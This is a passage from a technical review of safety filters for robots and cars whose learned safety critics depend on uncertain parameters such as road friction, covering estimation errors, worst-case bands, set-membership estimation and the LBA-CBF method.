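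The engineers run 75,683 random starts at each of the five values and count any run with a margin below 2.8 m as a failure. None fails, because the hardest start leaves a margin of 6.0 m. At any friction from 0.6 to 1.0, at most 0.1% of starting states are therefore unsafe. The probability that unlucky sampling made this bound wrong is at most 5 × 10⁻¹⁶, the sum of the five error probabilities.

Including ice requires many more runs to keep the margin small. At μ = 0.2, the stopping distance changes by 510 m per unit of friction, so the same grid would require a margin of about 25 m. A spacing of 0.01 reduces the margin to about 2.5 m, but covering friction from 0.2 to 1.0 then takes 81 grid points and 6.1 million runs. Ten values for each of the five parameters in BAS would give 100,000 combinations and about 7.6 billion runs.

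No formula gives L_θ for a walking robot, and tests may miss the steepest change in the value. L_θ may not even be finite, because the value can jump at the level of friction just sufficient to stop the robot before a ledge.

### When the value is smooth in θ

*Bridging Adaptivity and Safety* includes a theorem about when such a constant exists. Suppose the state changes by F(x,θ) in one step under the trained policy, and F changes by at most L per unit change in x or θ. The discounted value then has a finite Lipschitz constant in θ if the margins are Lipschitz too and

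γ(1+L) < 1

Two robots with slightly different friction drift apart, and the distance between them can grow by a factor of up to 1+L per step. The discount multiplies the weight of later margins by γ per step. The condition requires γ(1+L) < 1, so that the weight shrinks faster than the distance can grow.

*Agile But Safe* uses a discount factor γ of 0.999999, so L would have to be below about one millionth. Almost no moving robot can satisfy this. In one time step, position changes by speed times the length of the step, so with metres and seconds as units, L is at least 0.02 at 50 steps per second. Then γ has to be below 0.98, which gives an average horizon of about 50 steps, or one second. A faster control rate allows a larger γ but shortens each step, so the horizon stays at about a second. A car at 20 m/s takes longer than that to stop, 2.3 seconds on a dry road and about 10 seconds on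 ice.

The theorem applies to a value that multiplies a margin t steps ahead by γᵗ, whereas BAS trains its critic with the equation that mixes in the present margin. The same condition also gives a finite constant for that equation, because each update multiplies existing differences between neighbouring states by at most γ(1+L). But lowering γ increases the upward bias that this equation gives the value.

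*Certifiable Reachability Learning Using a New Lipschitz Continuous Value Function* (Li, Lee et al., 2024) proves a similar result for changes in the state. It studies tasks in which a robot must reach a target safely, and its value has the correct sign for every γ between 0 and 1. In its one-dimensional example, the distance between nearby states can grow by 1% per step, so the result requires γ below about 0.990. Without the discount, the value jumps at the edge of the set from which the target is reachable. Here too, a low γ makes distant margins hard for a network to distinguish from zero. At γ = 0.98 and 50 steps per second, the discount multiplies a margin ten seconds ahead by about 0.00004.

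The condition is sufficient but not necessary. For example, the braking car has a finite constant without a discount, as long as friction stays above a known minimum. BAS uses the theorem mainly to justify making the policy less sensitive to its inputs by penalizing and limiting the size of the network's weights. This may make the critic easier to train, but it does not provide the number needed for a grid test.

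### What the extra inputs cost

Wang and colleagues used 159 million grid points for their track car, and adding friction to the grid at ten values would raise that to 1.6 billion. A neural network avoids this growth, but it has to represent more with the same capacity. In simulation, Sahin and colleagues found that a filter with one critic for friction from 0.4 to 2.0 intervened only 0.7 to 2.2 percentage points more often than filters trained separately for each friction value.

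The critic also has less training data for each value of θ. If we divide each of five parameters into ten intervals, a million records average only ten per combination, spread over all states and actions. The network therefore has to generalize from similar values of θ, which can blur a sharp boundary between safe and unsafe parameters.

Rare parameter values have little influence on the training error. If 0.1% of the records come from icy roads, a 10 m error on all of them adds as much to the mean squared error as an error of about 0.3 m on every record. So the critic can be badly wrong on ice while its overall error looks small. Sampling icy roads more often helps reduce the error there.

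The critic still averages over any parameter it does not receive. Suppose it receives the friction but not the condition of the brakes, and one car in ten has worn brakes that provide only half the normal deceleration. On a dry road, at a distance of 40 m and a speed of 20 m/s, the safety value is +17.3 m with good brakes and −5.3 m with worn ones. The critic learns the average, +15.1 m, so the filter does not intervene even when the car has worn brakes and is about to crash.

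BAS has a similar gap, because its training also randomizes horizontal forces of up to 15 N, which it does not estimate. Motor strength, control delay and battery charge would cause the same problem if they varied. Adding all of them to the inputs would leave even less data for each combination of values, and some may be impossible to estimate from the robot's sensors.

A designer can combine the two main alternatives by giving the critic the parameters that the robot can estimate and training it against an adversary for the rest. Lin, Peng and Bansal (2024) do something similar for a four-legged robot in *One Filter to Deploy Them All*. They estimate from the robot's recent movements how far its behaviour departs from a simple model, and give the critic the size of this error as an input. The critic then assumes the worst disturbance within that limit, whether the cause is slipping, a heavy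 load or something nobody listed. The filter becomes more cautious when the robot moves less predictably, but it can't use knowledge of the cause. If the robot carried a known 5 kg payload, for example, the filter would treat the resulting error as a disturbance that could push the robot in any direction.

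## When the parameters given to the critic are wrong

A parameter-conditioned critic outputs the value for whatever θ it receives, so its output can have the wrong sign when θ is wrong. Suppose a car approaches an obstacle at 20 m/s on a road with a friction coefficient of 0.6, but the filter uses 0.9. The car starts braking 22.7 m away, needs 34.0 m to stop, and hits the obstacle at 11.5 m/s (42 km/h). If the true coefficient is 0.9 and the filter uses 0.6, the car just stops 11.3 m before the obstacle.

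For a car that only brakes, the dangerous error is overestimating friction, and the danger is greatest on slippery roads. An overestimate of 0.1 leaves the car 2.3 m short of the distance it needs when the true friction is 0.9, and 17 m short when it is 0.3. For a car that also has to steer, underestimating friction can be dangerous too.

### A racing car with the wrong friction

Sahin and colleagues measured the effect of both errors on a simulated car with eight state variables, including its speed, heading, steering angle and position across the track. Their critic receives these variables, the track edges for the next 254 m, the friction, and the scale of a worst-case disturbance that pushes and turns the car. The margin is the distance from the car's centre of gravity to the nearest track edge. The solver uses a known vehicle model instead of recorded driving. It starts from the margins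 at the end of a 12-second horizon and works backwards in steps of 0.05 s, taking the best action and the worst disturbance at each step.

At run time, the filter tests 129 candidate commands. Among those that keep the safety value high enough, it applies the one closest to the driver's command. If none qualifies, a recovery policy takes over. The task controller in the simulations is deliberately too aggressive, and without the filter it leaves the track in every run.

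Sahin and colleagues combined nine values of the true friction, from 0.52 to 1.32, with nine values of the friction given to the critic. They ran each of the 81 combinations 30 times.

| True friction | Assumed friction | Runs that left the track |
|---|---|---|
| Any tested value | Correct, or wrong by up to about 0.10 | 0% |
| 0.92 | 0.72 | 40% |
| 0.92 | 1.12 | 43% |
| 0.92 | 0.62 or 1.22 | about 90% |
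| 0.72 | 0.52 | 17% |
| 0.72 | 0.92 | 73% |

With 30 runs per combination, 40% and 43% differ by a single run, and a result of 0% is consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 10%. The overall pattern is still clear. An error of 0.1 did no visible harm, and an error of 0.3 made the filter nearly useless. The filter therefore needs accurate parameters, which are hard to get from an estimator like the one in BAS, which can be inaccurate for friction.

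Overestimating friction and underestimating it cause failures in different ways. As the assumed friction rose, the share of control steps in which the filter intervened fell from 92% to 60%. When the assumed friction is too high, the filter intervenes too little and the car runs wide. Assuming too little friction makes the filter intervene often, but Sahin and colleagues found that its cautious commands can themselves take the car off the track.

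This second failure is possible because a positive V(x,θ) at low friction applies only when the car's friction is actually low and the controller is suited to it. With more grip, the same steering angle can produce a larger sideways force and turn the car further than intended. The critic may also rate a recoverable state as unrecoverable. Then no candidate command qualifies, and the filter switches to a recovery policy that uses only extreme commands.

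Training a critic for one friction value doesn't avoid the problem. A critic trained only at 0.92 kept the car on the track at that value, but the car left the track in every run at 0.4 and 0.6, and in 33%, 57% and 53% of runs at 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0. The conditioned critic, given the correct friction, had no failures at any of these values. *Reach-Stabilize Control of Control-Affine Systems with Unknown Affine Parameters* (Dorsey, Garg and Goel, 2026) reports a similar contrast in two numerical examples. A controller that used a fixed, incorrect parameter didn't stay in the safe set, while one that used the true parameter stayed in it or returned to it, as did the paper's own controller, which adds margins to its safety condition.

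### Tests on a full-scale car

Sahin and colleagues also installed the filter in an electric passenger car on a closed, dry test area. A professional driver tried to leave a marked corridor at up to 20.8 m/s, and the filter changed the driver's commands 84% of the time. The car's centre of gravity stayed inside the corridor in every session. The hardest cornering and braking reached about 0.99 g, close to the tyres' limit.

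In some sessions with the real car, the critic received a friction of 0.80, 0.85 or 1.00 on a surface with an estimated friction of 0.92. The car stayed in the corridor each time. These errors lie within the range that was harmless in simulation, where the first failures appeared at 0.72 and 1.12. Nobody drove the real car with the critic set to 0.72 or 1.12, so the tests confirm that small errors are tolerable but don't establish how large an error causes failures on a real road.

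The tests covered an oval and a bean-shaped course but no wet or icy surfaces. The wheels can leave the corridor while the centre of gravity stays inside it, and the margin doesn't account for rollover or tyre wear. The measured accelerations differed from the vehicle model by up to 3.2 m/s² in some directions, so the friction value was not the only error. Sahin and colleagues treat the learned critic as uncertified and report only test results.

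### The minimum over a band

If an estimate may be slightly wrong, the filter can query the critic at several values of θ and use the lowest result:

W(x) = min over θ in B of V(x,θ)

B is a band of plausible values around the estimate. For the braking car, an estimate of 0.9 with a band of ±10% covers friction from 0.81 to 0.99. The filter then brakes at 25.2 m instead of 22.7 m, still far short of the 101.9 m that ice would require. This combines the two main alternatives to averaging, since the critic receives θ and the filter takes the worst case over B.

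Sahin and colleagues tried a ±10% band in simulation, on tracks that the critic had not trained on.

| True friction | Speed without band (m/s) | Speed with band (m/s) | Intervention without band | Intervention with band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 5.32 | 5.15 | 78.3% | 78.1% |
| 0.6 | 8.93 | 8.21 | 74.1% | 76.3% |
| 0.92 | 13.07 | 12.66 | 74.2% | 72.3% |
| 1.2 | 14.96 | 14.87 | 70.5% | 72.8% |
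| 1.6 | 16.84 | 16.75 | 70.4% | 73.7% |
| 2.0 | 18.91 | 18.61 | 69.9% | 75.9% |

The car never left the track in either case. The band slowed the car by 0.5% to 8%. The filter intervened up to 6 percentage points more often, except at a friction of 0.4 or 0.92, where it intervened slightly less often.

These runs measure the drawbacks of using the band but not how well it protects against wrong friction values, because the band was always centred on the true friction. At a friction of 0.92, a ±10% band covers errors of only about 0.09, and the critic tolerated errors of that size without the band.

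A wider band might even cause failures. If the safety value rises with friction, the minimum over a band from 0.72 to 1.12 is the value at 0.72. The car left the track in 40% of runs when the critic was given a friction of 0.72 and the true friction was 0.92.

### A fork with one icy branch

The minimum over θ can also be too optimistic, even when the band contains the true θ and the critic is exact. Suppose a road with good grip splits into two branches, one of which is icy, and the driver can't tell which. The car stays 3 m from the edge on the branch with good grip and slides 5 m beyond the edge on the icy one.

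| | Ice on the left | Ice on the right |
|---|---|---|
| Take the left branch | −5 m | +3 m |
| Take the right branch | +3 m | −5 m |

As in the hidden-ice example, the conditioned critic assumes a driver who knows θ and so always takes the safe branch. The value is +3 m for both positions of the ice, and so is the minimum over θ. For a driver who doesn't know θ, either branch leads to −5 m for one of the positions:

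min over θ of max over u = +3 m

max over u of min over θ = −5 m

These are V_know and V_fix for the fork. If both positions of the ice are equally likely, each branch has an average margin of −1 m. An averaged critic would therefore classify the fork as dangerous, while the minimum of the conditioned values would not.

Suppose the car approaches the fork at 20 m/s on a surface with a friction coefficient of 0.9. It can still avoid the gamble by stopping, if it starts braking at least 22.7 m before the fork. A filter that uses W(x) doesn't brake there, because for each θ a safe branch lies ahead.

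The filter detects the problem when it tests the state after each action, since the left branch is unsafe if the ice is on the left, and likewise for the right. But a filter that looks 0.05 s ahead detects this only 1 m before the fork. Applying the maximum and minimum in the correct order for one step is therefore not enough if the values for later steps still assume a driver who knows θ.

### When the order does not matter

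The two expressions are equal if one action is best under every θ. When the car is in front of an obstacle, full braking is the best action at any friction, so the minimum over a friction band is exact in that case.

A filter uses only the sign, and the two expressions agree in sign in more cases than they agree in value. Both are positive if a single policy is safe under every θ, and both are negative if some θ has no safe policy. Their signs differ when every θ has a safe policy but no single policy is safe for all of them. The simulated racing car may come close to this case, because commands suited to low grip caused failures on surfaces with more grip.

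Information can also remove the gap, but only if it arrives before the car has to commit to a branch. For example, if a sign before the fork shows which branch is icy, "follow the sign" is one policy that works in both cases.

### Narrowing the candidates while driving

A robot can gather such information by comparing its measurements with what each candidate θ predicts. *Set-membership estimation* keeps only the values of θ whose predictions match the measurements within the sensor error. If θ is constant and the stated error limits are correct, the true value stays in the set. Further data can never enlarge the set, a property that Suilen (2024) calls monotonic information gain in *A PSPACE Algorithm for Almost-Sure Rabin Objectives in Multi-Environment MDPs*.

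Ordinary driving may hardly shrink the set. Suppose friction could be anything from 0.2 to 1.0. Braking gently at 1.5 m/s² looks the same at all of these values. If the car brakes at 5 m/s² without sliding, friction must be at least 0.51, which is just enough to stop from 20 m/s within 40 m. The car therefore has to brake about as hard as an emergency stop requires to show that it could make one in that distance.

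The filter often has to act before the data arrive. A car travelling at 20 m/s, 110 m from the obstacle, can go another 8.1 m, which takes 0.4 s, before it must brake in case the road is icy. The filter therefore has to treat the road as icy until the data rule that out.

On a straight road, hard braking is both the safe action and a good test of friction. If the road turns out to be dry, the driver can release the brakes after a moment.

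In a bend, the test can conflict with the safe action because braking and cornering use the same tyre grip. At 20 m/s in a bend with a radius of 80 m, cornering takes 5 m/s², which requires a friction of 0.51. Braking at 5 m/s² at the same time raises the total to 7.1 m/s², which requires 0.72. If the true friction is 0.6, the car would have held the bend without the braking test, but the test makes it slide.

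A gentler test is unreliable because of how tyres produce force. They slip slightly against the road, and the force grows with slip up to a peak that depends on friction. Ojala (2026), in *Mapping Tire-Road Friction Coefficients Along Driven Trajectories*, notes that friction is only weakly observable until the tyre reaches this peak. Below the peak, estimators can use the slope of force against slip, but the slope is noisy and doesn't always correspond to the friction of the surface.

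*Bayesian Optimization-based Tire Parameter and Uncertainty Estimation for Real-World Data* (2025) shows the effect on a simulated tyre. It fits a tyre model to data with up to 2% slip, and the fitted curve rises far above the true peak. The estimate of the peak is accurate when the data extend to 8% slip and so include the peak. Fitting to data from gentle driving therefore overestimated grip, which is more dangerous on a slippery road than underestimating it.

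Sullivan, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous Emergency Braking With Driver-In-The-Loop*, look for a way to test how much friction is available without the driver noticing much. In their simulations, ordinary driving revealed the friction in use at each moment but not the maximum available. Braking hard at regular intervals would reveal the maximum, but no driver would accept that. Their controller instead adjusts the torque at the wheels so that the tyres work harder while the car still follows the driver's pedal input. In simulation, it identified dry, wet and snowy surfaces whenever the conditions allowed.

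Cameras can give a warning without loading the tyres, but only a rough one. Sullivan and colleagues cite friction coefficients from 0.3 to 0.9 for wet roads, which correspond to stopping distances from 68 m down to 22.7 m at 20 m/s. Cars that have already driven the same road can also provide measurements. Ojala's method, tested in simulation, picks out moments of high slip in recorded data and builds a map of friction along the route, which connected cars could share. A map can be out of date if the road has frozen since the last car passed.

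### Giving the critic the uncertainty

At the fork, the correct value depends on which models are still plausible, so a critic that receives only the state and one θ can't represent it. *The Value Problem for Multiple-Environment MDPs with Parity Objective* (Chatterjee, Doyen and colleagues, 2025) solves such problems exactly for a finite list of models that share the same states. It looks for one strategy that works in all of them.

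For each observation that would rule out at least one model, their method first checks whether the controller could stay safe under the remaining models. It then finds the states from which the controller can stay safe before any such observation, allowing only actions that are safe in every model. At the fork, this rules out both branches, so the controller can only stop.

The computing time can double with each additional model, because the method may have to consider every subset of the models. Ten friction values, for example, have 1,023 non-empty subsets. If each measurement only raises the lowest plausible friction or lowers the highest, the plausible values always form an interval, and only 55 intervals are possible. A critic could then take the two ends of the interval as inputs instead of a single estimate.

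If the car can't stop before the fork, choosing a direction by coin toss gives it a 50% chance of being safe wherever the ice is, while always going left gives it no chance if the ice is on the left. Chatterjee and colleagues note that random choices are unnecessary when a strategy can succeed with certainty, but can raise the guaranteed probability of success when no strategy can.

*Deception Game* (2023) extends the Isaacs equation to a state that includes the robot's beliefs about another agent's intentions. The resulting controller seeks information when safety depends on it. For example, it may prompt the other agent to reveal its intentions.

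Paudel and Borquez (2026), in *Estimation-Aware Reachability*, do something similar for uncertainty about the robot's position. Their safety value depends on both the estimated position and its uncertainty. It treats unexpected measurements as an adversary with limited strength and enlarges the obstacle when the estimate is less certain. In a simulated drone task, a filter that ignored this uncertainty allowed collisions in 70.8% of 2,000 runs, while the uncertainty-aware filter allowed none. In a car task, the rates were 61.3% and zero.

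A filter with a fixed safety margin large enough for the worst uncertainty also prevented every collision in the car task, but it intervened in 49% of time steps, compared with 29% for the uncertainty-aware filter. The 98.9% guarantee applies to each moment, not to a whole run, so the remaining risk can add up. Paudel and Borquez did not test the approach on unknown friction or mass, but it could apply there too.

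### A bank of candidate models

*LBA-CBF* (look-back adaptive control barrier functions; AL-Sunni, Radu and colleagues, 2026) narrows the candidates during operation and enforces safety for those that remain. A control barrier function is a safety measure with a limit on how fast the robot may decrease it, similar to the gradual filter of Oh and colleagues. *LBA-CBF* derives this measure from the distance to obstacles instead of a learned critic.

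At each step, the program does the following:

1. It predicts the latest movement with every model in a fixed bank, each with different parameters.
2. It adds up each model's prediction errors over the last W steps.
3. It keeps the models whose total error is within a tolerance η of the best one.
4. It picks the command closest to the task controller's that satisfies the safety condition under every model it kept.

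With η = 0, the filter trusts the model that fits best. With a very large η, it protects against the whole bank.

Classical set-membership estimation can't restore a parameter value it has discarded, so it can fail when the parameters change, for instance when a drone drops its payload. LBA-CBF uses only the last W steps of data, so it can adapt.

The safety proof requires the filter to keep at least one model that is no more optimistic than reality. A large enough η always achieves this if the bank contains such a model, but the robot can't calculate how large η must be, so AL-Sunni and colleagues choose it by experiment. The proof also assumes that some command satisfies all the remaining models, which fails at the fork. When no command qualified in their simulations, the program applied the task controller's command unchanged.

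They tested the method on a simulated drone that had to pass through five gaps between obstacles. It carried an unknown payload equal to 30% of its mass, and the wind reversed three times without warning. The bank held 11,341 models, and W covered 0.1 s. Each filter ran from the same 26 starting positions.

| Filter | No collision | No collision and reached the goal |
|---|---|---|
| True parameters | 100% | 100% |
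| LBA-CBF, at each of three tolerances | 100% | 100% |
| Adaptive estimate with a shrinking safety margin | 88% | 88% |
| L1 adaptive estimate | 69% | 62% |
| Disturbance observer | 62% | 62% |
| Fixed worst case | 100% | 0% |
| Fixed nominal model | 46% | 0% |

The fixed worst-case filter avoided collisions only by flying out of the test area. In another test that included altered courses, raising η from 0 to 0.05 increased the median closest distance to an obstacle from 16.7 to 26.7 cm.

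The comparison favours LBA-CBF somewhat, because its bank included the payload's mass. The three adaptive filters estimated only an extra force, although a payload also changes how strongly the rotors accelerate the drone.

A small real drone flying past an obstacle in wind from a fan kept a safe distance in all eight runs with LBA-CBF, but failed in six of eight with the fixed model. A small-scale racing car with slippery plastic tyres completed six laps with LBA-CBF and crashed with a fixed model. All the hardware tests used η = 0, so they show that fast estimation can work but don't test the protection against several plausible models.

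Wind and payload affect a drone all the time, which is probably why a tenth of a second of data was enough. The plastic tyres slipped constantly, so the car's motion also showed how much grip they had. A car that drives gently for longer than the window has no recent evidence about friction, so every friction value fits almost equally well. With η = 0, the filter may then use whichever value happens to fit the sensor noise best. A larger η would keep all the values and make the filter cautious again.

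### Testing an object before lifting it

Robots that handle objects can often gather information at less risk. In *Safety filtering of robotic manipulation under environment uncertainty*, Johansson, Lindmark and colleagues (2025) simulate two robot arms passing a box from one to the other. The box's mass and its friction against the grippers are uncertain. Their program first simulates the whole plan with typical values, then simulates only the moments closest to failure again, using 2,304 combinations of mass and friction.

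Each combination gets a risk score between 0 and 1, where 1 means the box is about to slip or a motor has reached its limit. The program averages the scores, weighted by how likely each combination is, and rejects the plan if the average at any of these moments is 0.75 or more. At first, the average was 0.733 at the most critical moment for slipping and 0.781 at the most critical moment for the motors, so the program rejected the plan. With a narrower distribution of mass and friction, the two averages fell to 0.319 and 0.367, and the plan passed.

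The narrower distribution was meant to represent the result of a test action, but no robot performed one. Johansson and colleagues also assumed a favourable result, since the new distribution was centred on a lighter box with better grip. A real test could just as well reveal a heavy, slippery box and raise the risk.

Like an averaged critic, the score can hide unsafe combinations. If 10% of all combinations score 1 and the rest score 0.3, the average is 0.37, and the plan passes. In this experiment, the risk was low across the narrower distribution, so the average did not hide any unsafe combinations. Checking the highest score as well as the average would reveal such cases without extra simulation.

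A suitable test might be to lift the box a few millimetres. The robot could work out the box's mass from the motor torque, and the box would land undamaged if it slipped. But the robot still needs a safe alternative if the box is too heavy, and Johansson and colleagues leave that policy to future work.
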